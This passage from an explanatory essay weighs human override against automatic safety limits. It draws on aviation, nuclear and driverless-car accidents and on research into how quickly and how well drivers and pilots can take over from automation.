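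Meaningful control in this sense doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both conditions, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly to blame.

As a practical remedy, Just Security suggests that states specify who makes each judgement, when and where. This would at least expose cases like the lift, where two people each rely on the other.

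### Whether design-stage control excuses removing the operator

If developers and commanders already exercise control, a manufacturer or an army could argue that the operator is unnecessary. Some writers come close to this view. Trabucco thinks that requiring a person to authorise each strike would lose much of the advantage of an autonomous weapon. The engineer Missy Cummings argued in 2019 that people make so many mistakes with automation that authorities should instead certify machines that perform a task better than people do.

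Calvert thinks certification fits within meaningful human control, because the certifier is one of the people whose understanding the tracing condition requires. But he reports that engineers have no established way to test such systems for both wrong actions and failures to act. Until they have one, a certificate can't fully replace someone who might notice a problem.

Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise a Dutch government position that human control at the planning stage can be enough. They object that the conditions that justified a launch may no longer hold when the weapon strikes. An operator might see the change, but the planner will already have made the decision.

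The life-cycle view alone does not justify removing anyone, nor does it show that the operator should stay. Trabucco explicitly does not claim that the stages add up to meaningful control. To decide whether to keep the operator, designers still need to compare expected losses, as Inagaki does. An operator with no time to act adds little safety and may only end up taking the blame.

### Attempts to measure it

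Engineers have recently tried to turn the theory into something they can check. Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, proposes mapping everyone who can influence a system, from the user and manufacturer to regulators and the public. Designers would then ask what each person knows, what each can change, and whether the system has a backup if one of them fails. The map also shows how people can correct a system after it enters service, through software updates or better training. Airbus made this kind of correction when it changed the spoiler rule after Warsaw.

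His framework doesn't produce measurements, but he describes a scoring method for automated driving that he and colleagues published in 2024. The method estimates how much meaningful control each person involved can exercise and combines the estimates into a score for tracing. Tracking is harder to measure because someone first has to define the relevant human reasons and then check that the system acts on them.

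*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) studies drivers of partly automated cars. It combines measurements of their behaviour with questionnaires and their own accounts to find out which ways of sharing control let them feel in control, and whether objective measurements match that feeling. In one arrangement, full control passes between car and driver depending on whether the driver is applying force to the steering wheel. Comparing the feeling with the measurements is useful because a driver can feel in control of a car that is about to stop responding to them. The study leaves out the engineers and regulators, so it can assess only part of what the theory covers.

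A system can also respond perfectly to the reasons of the people closest to it but fail to respond to those of people further away. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point in applying the theory to AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. A car would have this problem if it braked exactly as its driver liked but too late for the safety margin a regulator intended. A single score that averaged how well the car responded to each of them could hide the failure.

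## When events fall outside the designers' assumptions

All four positions depend on how well designers can foresee emergencies. The argument for hard limits requires designers to be right about nearly every case, and supporters of the operator usually point to accidents in which designers were wrong. In the Warsaw accident, the designers had assumed that an aircraft on the ground would have either its weight on both main legs or its wheels turning. Other accidents began with similar assumptions that failed for very different reasons.

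### Pilot against autopilot

According to Inagaki, researchers at the University of Illinois noticed in the 1970s that a pilot and a computer could each choose a reasonable action and still conflict. He also describes a "supervisory override" on some aircraft, which lets the pilot strengthen a manoeuvre that seems too weak by adding force to the controls while the autopilot stays on. This works only if the pilot intends the same manoeuvre that the autopilot is making.

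The Airbus A310 and A300-600 have ordinary control columns. Pushing on the column did not disconnect the autopilot while it was flying a go-around, which means abandoning a landing and climbing away. The designers presumably wanted to stop an accidental knock from disconnecting the autopilot close to the ground. They assumed that a pilot who wanted to take over would press the disconnect button.

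An airliner's tail has two surfaces that raise and lower the nose. The elevator is a hinged flap that the pilot moves with the control column. The stabiliser is the larger surface in front of it, which moves slowly, has more effect and stays where it is set. If a pilot held the elevator down to descend during an automatic go-around, the autopilot compensated by moving the stabiliser to raise the nose, and it set the aircraft to climb more strongly the harder the pilot tried to descend.

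On 11 February 1991 an Interflug A310 with 109 people on board was about to land at Moscow when the controller told the crew to go around because the runway was occupied. The captain thought the nose was rising too steeply and pushed the column forward, believing that this would disconnect the autopilot. Pushing the column disconnected it only after the aircraft had reached the altitude selected for the go-around. By then the stabiliser was far out of position, and neither pilot noticed that the autopilot had disconnected. The aircraft climbed almost vertically to 5,580 feet, stalled and dived below 1,500 feet. It stalled four times in just over six minutes. The crew regained control after they reduced thrust and unintentionally moved the stabiliser, and nobody was hurt.

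The German investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft. They blamed a breakdown between the crew and the automatic systems, and noted that the pilots had missed the warnings. The captain had 6,399 flying hours, but only 730 of them were on the A310.

The 1994 Nagoya crash, which killed 264 of the 271 people on board China Airlines 140, grew out of the same conflict. According to the Japanese investigators' 1996 report, the first officer knocked the go-around lever at about 1,070 feet, and the crew then engaged the autopilots while still in go-around mode. As he pushed forward on the controls to get back to the landing path, the stabiliser moved from 5.3 degrees nose-up to 12.3, close to its limit. The crew got no warning that it was moving. They disconnected the autopilots about half a minute later, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. As the aircraft slowed, an automatic protection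 against stalling applied full thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over and tried to climb away, but the nose rose past 50 degrees and the aircraft stalled. It hit the ground about 100 seconds after the first officer knocked the lever.

By then the designers knew about the problem. Similar incidents had occurred in 1985 and 1989, as well as at Moscow, and in June 1993 Airbus had offered airlines a modification that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode if a pilot above 400 feet pushed the column with a force of more than about 15 kg. Airbus only recommended the change, and China Airlines had decided to wait until the computers needed repair. The French authorities made the modification compulsory after the crash.

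### Gusts at Bilbao

On the night of 7 February 2001, an Iberia A320 with 143 people on board was landing at Bilbao in gusty wind. According to *A320, Bilbao Spain, 2001*, one of the pilots was early in training on the route, and a safety pilot was also in the cockpit. FlightGlobal reported that an updraft caught the aircraft at 200 feet and the crew lowered the nose to compensate. At 50 feet a downdraft hit it and the airspeed fell. The crew pulled the nose up (the flare) to soften the landing, but the aircraft's stall protection overrode them.

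The sensors were working. The gusts had changed the angle at which the air met the wing, and both pilots had moved their sidesticks sharply. FlightGlobal described the protection as oversensitive to that combination. The protection lowered the nose when the aircraft was perhaps three seconds from the ground. The crew tried to go around, but RVS's *IB 1456 hard landing, A320, Bilbao airport, Spain, February 2001* explains that the protection prevented that too.

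The aircraft hit the runway while descending at about 1,200 feet a minute. Its nose gear collapsed and it slid for about 1,000 metres. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, 25 people were injured in the evacuation, one of them seriously. The Spanish investigators took more than five years to finish their report, which attributed the accident to the activation of the protection in a combination of gusts, windshear and stick movements "not considered in the design", as quoted by the Aviation Safety Network.

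The rule had to distinguish a wing about to stall from a wing passing through a gust, and the two can look alike for a second or so. Waiting longer would have made them easier to tell apart but allowed a real stall to develop further. The crew knew they were over a runway and needed to flare, but the protection could not take that into account. With a soft limit they could have pulled through it, although they might then have stalled in the downdraft. Airbus kept the hard limit but modified how the protection responded to sudden changes, and regulators made the new software compulsory. Airbus had modified this protection once before.

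### False readings

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth. Three units on board measured airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and other quantities, and one of them began to send brief false readings, or spikes. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), explains how the spikes got past a check designed to remove them.

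The flight computers compared the three measurements of the angle of attack. If all three agreed, the computers used the average of units 1 and 2. If unit 1 or unit 2 differed too much from the others, the computers used a stored value instead for 1.2 seconds. This handled a single spike well, but if a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could accept it as valid.

Many of the spikes occurred because the faulty unit attached the label for one quantity to the value of another. When it labelled the altitude of 37,012 feet as an angle of attack, the computers read it as an angle of more than 50 degrees, far beyond any at which an airliner can fly, and pushed the nose down.

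Most of the people without seat belts hit the ceiling. The captain pulled back on his stick and later told investigators that this seemed to have no effect at first. The pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds, and the aircraft lost 650 feet before the crew returned it to its previous altitude. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again, less violently. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed safely.

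Engineers had reviewed the design, analysed its safety and tested it in simulations in the early 1990s without finding the flaw. The ATSB concluded that they had not fully considered frequent spikes, but that the design met the safety standard. Regulators accept a failure of this severity, which they call "hazardous", if it is expected no more than about once in 10 million flight hours. This was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours. Although the designers had not foreseen this event, regulators had accepted in advance that some events this severe would happen.

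Airbus redesigned the check and, in the meantime, gave crews a procedure for shutting down a unit that failed in this way. A crew used the procedure when another Qantas A330 had the same fault in December 2008, and the flight returned without a pitch-down. This is only limited evidence that the procedure works, because the fault had also occurred without a pitch-down in 2006, before the procedure existed.

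Comparing sensors also fails when two of them are wrong together. In November 2014, ice froze two of the three angle-of-attack vanes on a Lufthansa A321 that had just left Bilbao. The two frozen vanes agreed with each other, so the computers rejected the third, which was correct. As the aircraft climbed and flew faster, the angle-of-attack protection lowered the nose. According to the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, the crew took about a minute to stop the descent, at around 27,000 feet. Airbus has no single switch for disabling the protection, but the crew had enough height and time to work out another way. They switched off one of the air data units, which disabled the protection, and flew on for about two hours to their destination. The FAA, the US regulator, later ordered software that was better at detecting blocked vanes.

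Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three vanes has a probability p of 1 in 10,000 of giving a false reading. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 3p², or 3 in 100 million. Suppose also that ice has a 1 in a million chance of freezing two vanes together. This is more than 30 times as likely as two separate failures. Adding more vanes of the same kind would help little, so the designers' estimate of the risk depends mainly on whether they considered ice.

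### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than older 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to lift the nose at high angles of attack. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like its predecessors, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser to lower the nose. MCAS operated when the flaps were up and the pilots were flying by hand, and it used only one angle-of-attack sensor at a time.

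Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It acted only when both the angle of attack and the load on the aircraft were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. When test flights showed that the handling also needed correcting at low speed, Boeing dropped the load condition and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. One false sensor reading was now enough to trigger MCAS. Pilots could stop it and move the stabiliser back with the electric trim switches on their control columns, but five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could add another 2.5 degrees.

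Boeing accepted a single sensor because it expected the pilots to be the safeguard. Its safety assessment assumed that they would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and begin to correct it within about four seconds. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without reproducing the other effects of a faulty sensor, such as the control column shaking to warn of a stall and the instruments giving conflicting speeds and altitudes. A US House of Representatives committee later found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator, and had rated the result "catastrophic".

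Boeing had also disabled one way of stopping MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back cut off any electric movement of the stabiliser in the opposite direction. This cut-off did not apply to MCAS, which had to work while the pilot was pulling back because that is when the angle of attack gets too high. Two switches between the pilots could still cut all electric power to the stabiliser, but Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

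In their final report of 2019, Indonesian investigators described two flights by the same Lion Air aircraft. Mechanics had installed a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high. On the first flight, on 28 October 2018, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, used the cut-off switches, which took them more than three minutes. They flew on to Jakarta but didn't record everything, and the airline put the aircraft back into service. The next morning, a different captain countered MCAS more than 20 times without using the switches. He then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less fully each time, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

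After that crash Boeing reminded pilots of the procedure with the cut-off switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302 used it on 10 March 2019, after a sensor on their aircraft failed. It stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser pushing the nose down. With the power off, they could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the air loads made the wheel too heavy to turn. The flight data indicate that the crew restored the electric power. MCAS then acted again and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The thrust setting contributed, because a slower aircraft would have been easier to control, but the crew were also dealing with a shaking control column and false readings.

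Regulators grounded the MAX, and the grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. The revised MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high. It also can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the column alone, so they no longer have to diagnose the fault before they can stop the dive. Boeing could have made all three changes before the first crash, because none of them depended on anything the accidents revealed about the physics of the aircraft.

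### The Cruise robotaxi

The designers of a driverless car have to decide in advance what it should do after a crash as well as before it. A stopped car may cause another collision, so Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after minor collisions. They were supposed to stay in place after serious ones.

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and adding to her serious injuries. The engineering firm Exponent, working for lawyers whom Cruise had hired, reported in 2024 that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs, but the software did not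 recognise that a person was there. The car stopped the second time because the software detected a fault when a wheel turned at the wrong speed.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars so that they would stay put after more kinds of collision. Nobody was in the car to override the software. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been a collision and stopped to look.

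A designer can expect a car to misjudge some collisions. The weakness here was that the car moved off after a crash without first locating the person it had hit. The accident also differs from the aircraft cases because the car did not have to decide within seconds what to do after its first stop. Waiting there for a remote operator would have blocked a lane and created some risk from other traffic, but at city speeds that risk was small compared with the danger of running someone over by driving away.

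### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The pilots did not have to intervene because the autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigators at BEA. BEA adds that the pitch-down probably happened as control passed from one computer to another.

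Airbus traced a possible cause to the elevator aileron computer, which controls surfaces on the tail and wings. In a notice to airlines, reproduced in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the company identified a vulnerability to solar flares in one version of the hardware running software called L104. High-energy particles can change a value stored in a computer's memory. According to *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) from EASA, the European regulator, in the worst case the elevator could then move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure.

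On 28 November 2025 EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. The order covered about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family, according to The National's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025). Most needed only a return to the previous software, which took about three hours according to AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* Before the Nagoya crash, China Airlines had been free to postpone a modification that would probably have saved the aircraft, but this time the authorities made the fix mandatory even though nobody had been seriously hurt.

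The software that airlines removed, L104, was itself a safety improvement. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) listed it among the changes that keep the flight envelope protections available more of the time. EASA attributes the vulnerability to that update, but in January 2026 NTSB investigators still called the software design only a possible contributing factor.

The industry also knew about the risk from radiation. The ATSB had been unable to establish whether radiation caused the Qantas fault, but in 2011 it called radiation a continuing risk to aircraft equipment. *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion among system-safety engineers, points out that European and US regulators had long required protection against it. One standard remedy is to store critical values three times, so that two matching copies can override a corrupted one. A contributor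 guesses that L104 added a new function without protecting the data it needed. If so, the designers had foreseen the hazard but failed to apply the remedy everywhere.

### How much was lack of foresight

These cases differ in what people already knew and in what the operators could do. Yet they are often cited as proof that designers can't foresee emergencies, so operators should make the final decision.

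| Case | What people knew beforehand | What the operators could do |
|---|---|---|
| Interflug, Moscow | Similar incidents in 1985 and 1989 | Press a disconnect button, which the crew believed they didn't need |
| China Airlines, Nagoya | The same, plus Moscow; a modification was available | Disconnect the autopilot, which left the stabiliser out of position |
| Iberia, Bilbao | Not this combination of gusts and stick movements | Nothing in the time left |
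| Qantas 72 | Not this pattern of spikes | Nothing until the command ended |
| Lion Air 610 | A slow response could be catastrophic | Use cut-off switches, without having been told about MCAS |
| Ethiopian 302 | The first crash | Use the switches, then turn a wheel that was too heavy |
| Cruise | Cars should stay put after serious crashes | Nothing, because nobody was on board |
| JetBlue | Radiation can corrupt data | Little was needed, because the autopilot recovered |

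Bilbao and Qantas 72 are the clearest examples of events that the designers had not foreseen. In most of the other cases, somebody had enough information to see the danger but judged it unlikely or not urgent, or left the pilots to deal with it. Designers have more time than operators, but they also have schedules and budgets, and a test pilot's bad result may never reach the person who approves the design. China Airlines had already been offered the modification it needed but had not installed it, so more imagination would not have helped.

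The inference is also weak because many of these systems had poor overrides or poor information. A push on the column would have been enough at Moscow and Nagoya if it had disconnected the autopilot. Comparing two sensors would probably have prevented both MAX crashes. Designers don't need to foresee the particular emergency to make either change. They need only allow for the possibility that the machine is wrong and give the operator a simple way to stop it. Jalaeian and colleagues similarly recommend displays that let people see that something is abnormal before anyone can tell what it is. The Qantas crew instead received a stream of mostly false warnings.

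So the cases support giving pilots a way to disconnect a faulty protection more strongly than they support letting them exceed a working one. Bilbao is the only case in which a hard limit with accurate data stopped a crew from doing what the situation needed. The automatic system in the MAX was not a hard limit, and the pilots had the legal authority and the physical means to stop it, but they had no explanation of what it was and no way of stopping it that worked at high speed.

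Giving crews an easier way to remove protections is also risky. In December 2014, the crew of an Indonesia AirAsia A320 tried to clear a recurring fault by cutting the power to two flight computers in the air. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft lost its stall protection. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and all 162 people on board died. Airbus's 2024 list of improvements includes a change that prevents an unwarranted simultaneous reset of both computers, which would make this mistake harder to repeat.

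A list of accidents also leaves out the emergencies that rules prevented. When the computers stop a pilot short of a stall, there is usually no investigation or report. Malinge's accident rates allow a rough estimate of how many accidents were avoided. If jets with fly-by-wire protection had lost control as often as the previous generation, their 212 million flights would have included about 15 such accidents instead of about two. That count excludes the two MAX crashes because the MAX lacks this kind of protection, but including them as failures of automatic rules would only raise the total to about four. The limits can't explain the whole difference, but their benefit could still be large despite a handful of well-known failures.

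Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) reports no fatal loss-of-control accidents involving its aircraft in the past 10 years, a period that begins just after the AirAsia crash. It also reports about one serious upset every two years. The upset rate is more useful for judging how well designers anticipated events, because it includes events that ended well, but Airbus doesn't separate upsets its protections caused from those they helped contain.

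Pritchett's complaint that accident statistics omit pilots' successes applies here too. The Lion Air crew of 28 October saved their aircraft, and investigators looked closely at the flight only because the next one crashed. To compare rules with people properly, airlines would have to record every time a protection acted, whether it should have acted, and how the crew responded. Flight recorders already hold most of this information, but an engineer usually has to judge what would have happened without the protection to decide whether it should have acted.

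The redesigns are indirect evidence of what engineers concluded from studying each failure. None removed the automatic function altogether. After the Nagoya and MAX crashes, where pilots had tried to counteract a system that kept moving the stabiliser, Airbus and Boeing gave pilots more power to override the automation. After Bilbao and Qantas 72, Airbus corrected the rule and left the pilots' authority unchanged. Manufacturers have commercial reasons to keep systems they already built and certified, so their choices aren't conclusive, but regulators reviewed and accepted each one.

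## Whether a person can take over within seconds

An override is useful only if someone can use it in time. Boeing relied on 737 MAX pilots to respond faster than one of its own test pilots had. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why designers tend to expect too much of the person who takes over.

Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can. Operators keep the tasks that the designers could not automate, which are often the hardest. They also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

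An experienced operator of an industrial process can move it to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. These skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner when it fails. Something has probably gone wrong with the process by then too, so the operator needs more skill than usual. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. In manually run plants, operators often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who suddenly has to take over doesn't have that knowledge.

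Watching is no easier, because experiments from the 1940s onwards showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, as the autopilot did on China Airlines 006.

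Bainbridge wrote that if a failure can do its damage within a few seconds, the response must be automatic, whatever it costs. If no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. People can shut down a process by hand if it will stay safe for several minutes while they work out what is happening. For failures in between, thoroughly practised responses can give people more time, provided that the training covers every type of failure. Her final irony is that the most reliable machines may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

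### The nuclear industry's time limits

German nuclear rules apply similar reasoning by requiring any safety action needed in the first 30 minutes of an accident to be automatic. Operators may act sooner, but the plant's safety must not depend on it. The 30 minutes give them time to read the instruments, work out what has happened and check their conclusion with colleagues.

The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, first published in 1984, sets minimum times for operators to diagnose an event and then carry out the necessary actions. These times vary with the type of event and the work involved. If an accident leaves less time, designers cannot count on the operators and have to automate the response. The American approach fits each task more closely than the German rule's single figure, but it depends on more estimates.

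The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows why engineers want this margin. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure. The valve should have closed again, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room went out, which showed only that the control system had sent the command to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had shut.

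About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began forcing water into the reactor. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling system under pressure. They had learned in training not to let it fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. Less than three minutes after the pumps started, they shut one off and cut back the flow from the other. The level was misleading, because the reactor was losing water even as the tank filled. More than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes.

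The leak continued for over two hours, until a supervisor who had just arrived suggested closing a second valve in the same pipe. About half the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

So the automatic system had done what the German rule requires. The rule ensures that a plant does not need its operators in the first half-hour, but it does not stop them from interfering. The operators were also following a rule, written by people who had a different kind of fault in mind. A crew at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cut back the cooling in the same way 18 months earlier, without damaging the reactor. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had warned colleagues about it, but the warning never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

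The US regulator afterwards told operators of similar reactors not to override an automatic safety system unless leaving it on would make the plant unsafe. Once the emergency pumps had started, operators could normally turn them off only after they had run for at least 20 minutes and the water was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point.

### Expected and unexpected emergencies

Airline pilots practise emergencies regularly. In 2013, the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, published a study testing how well this practice prepares pilots to respond. They put 18 working pilots in a realistic Boeing 747 simulator. All 18 responded correctly when emergencies arose in the form they had practised, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. When the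 same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

The pilots still remembered the procedures. In ordinary training, pilots know which emergency is coming and when, so they practise responding to the problem but not recognising it. The experiment was small, but it compared the same pilots on the same emergencies, so differences in ability cannot explain the result. Pilots probably do worse on real flights, where a failure is more of a surprise. Startled pilots may abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind, according to a study for EASA.

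Something like this seems to have happened on Air France 447. On 1 June 2009 the A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The computers received conflicting speeds and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting outside the cockpit. One of the two co-pilots took over quickly, announcing within about two seconds that he had the controls.

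The procedure was to hold a suitable nose angle and thrust until the speeds became reliable again, which took less than a minute. Instead, the co-pilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled roughly a minute after the autopilot had disconnected. The captain returned about half a minute later but could not work out what was happening either. The aircraft hit the ocean four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and all 228 people on board died.

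The French investigators concluded that the crew never understood that they had stalled. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The software added to the confusion. It was programmed to reject angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed was below 60 knots, because the sensors are unreliable at such low speeds, so the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. The warning sounded again when the pilot lowered the nose and the speed rose, which made the correct action appear to make things worse.

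### How quickly drivers respond

There is far more data on drivers. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself and the driver may do something else, but must take over when the car asks. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from the request, or the appearance of the hazard, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average across 520 groups and conditions was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for each group or condition ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

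Experiments that compared two conditions directly show what makes the difference:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 |
| More time available | +1.35 |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 |
| Request by sound or vibration rather than only a visual signal | −1.41 |

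The figures for closed eyes, anticipation, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Drivers with more time probably took longer because they used the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their position. A quick takeover is therefore not necessarily a good one. In several of the experiments, drivers with little time responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard.

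The average is also a poor guide to how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the most likely to crash. Suppose half of drivers respond within 2.5 seconds and response times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5, the average is about 2.8 seconds, but one driver in 100 takes more than 8 seconds and about three in 1,000 take more than 10. Real averages also leave out participants who never responded. Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car, so the figures are better evidence of what slows drivers down than of how long they take on the road.

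Some cars give drivers far less than 2.72 seconds to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real vehicles in situations their systems could not handle. Their takeover requests came only about half a second before the vehicles left their lane. A driver who waited for the request would almost certainly have been too late.

### Holding the wheel without understanding the road

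Some researchers measure takeover time up to the moment a driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, prefer to measure it up to the first deliberate input. Researchers usually define this as a steering angle of more than two degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. Even this input shows only that the driver has begun to act, and the action may be wrong.

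Understanding the traffic situation seems to be harder than returning to the controls. *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a more difficult distracting task made drivers' takeovers worse but did not delay the return of their hands to the wheel. Zhang and colleagues cite another in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to notice and process the request. The two results are compatible, because recognising a request to take over is much easier than working out where the other cars are.

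In a simulator experiment by Schnebelen and colleagues, participants read a text on a side screen for about six minutes while the car followed another at 110 km/h. The car in front then changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead. Two faster cars were approaching in the next lane, and the first entered the driver's blind spot three seconds after the takeover request. To avoid a crash, the driver had to move between the two cars, slow down and move in behind both, or brake hard enough to stop. In an earlier study with a similar scenario, 59% of participants hit another vehicle, even though eight seconds is about three times the average takeover time.

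Schnebelen and colleagues also tested the memory, attention and coordination of 113 participants. People with better spatial working memory, people with better hand-eye coordination and people who drove more were each more likely to avoid a collision. A model based on such measures predicted the outcome correctly about 71% of the time. If roughly half the drivers again collided, guessing would have been right about half the time, so the tests help, but not enough for a carmaker to know which drivers it can rely on. The 113 also exclude some people who lost control or did not respond, and a designer would have to count them as failures.

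The difference between taking the controls and understanding the situation is even clearer when people have just woken up. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, let 24 people nap in a reclining simulator seat after no more than about four hours' sleep the night before. The car then raised the seat and gave them 30 seconds to take over. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, people woken from deeper sleep did not take over significantly later than people who were already awake, but they made more driving errors afterwards. Their hearts beat faster while their brain activity still resembled sleep. They took over on an empty, straight road, and traffic would have made the task harder.

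Aviation guidelines recommend that pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. In 2011 an Air Canada first officer went back to work less than a minute after waking. He pushed the nose down to avoid another aircraft, which was passing safely below, and injured several passengers.

The studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed suggest that a car should give its driver between 5 and 15 seconds' notice, depending on the situation and on whether the researchers cared most about safety, efficiency or comfort. On average, the suggested notice consisted of 2.65 seconds for taking over and a 6-second buffer. Many experiments allow 7 seconds, but drivers given that long often have a poor understanding of the traffic. Giving much more notice can also cause problems, because drivers may see no danger and treat the request as a false alarm.

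Liang and colleagues would rather have the car predict how long each driver will need to take over and add a buffer. In their experiment for *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), drivers took over at 100 km/h and rated how much more or less time they would have liked. Their answers can help make a takeover comfortable, but a driver who has missed a car in the blind spot won't know to ask for more time. The car also can't give a slow driver more time if it has only just detected the obstacle.

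### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with a safety driver at the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds:

- **5.6 seconds before impact:** the radar detected her. The software then kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.
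- **1.2 seconds:** the software recognised that a collision was imminent, but it suppressed any braking for one second.
- **0.2 seconds:** the suppression ended. The car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently.
- **0.02 seconds:** the driver took the steering wheel. She braked after the impact.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because the software produced many false alarms. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard or plan a way round it, and the driver time to take over. But the car did not warn her when the delay began, and at about 43 mph it travelled 19 metres before the alarm sounded.

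Two other decisions made the car more dependent on the safety driver. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software was designed to slow the car only gradually, even though braking hard would have made the impact less severe. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

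The driver had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash, and the NTSB found that a television programme was streaming on her phone. It judged that an attentive driver would probably have had time to prevent the crash, and named her failure to watch the road as the main cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

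The designers of Auto-GCAS also worried about false activations, but their system flies the whole escape if the pilot does nothing. Uber's designers dealt with false activations by leaving the rest of the job to the driver. That could work only if she was already watching the road, and Bainbridge had explained why people in that position stop watching.

### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

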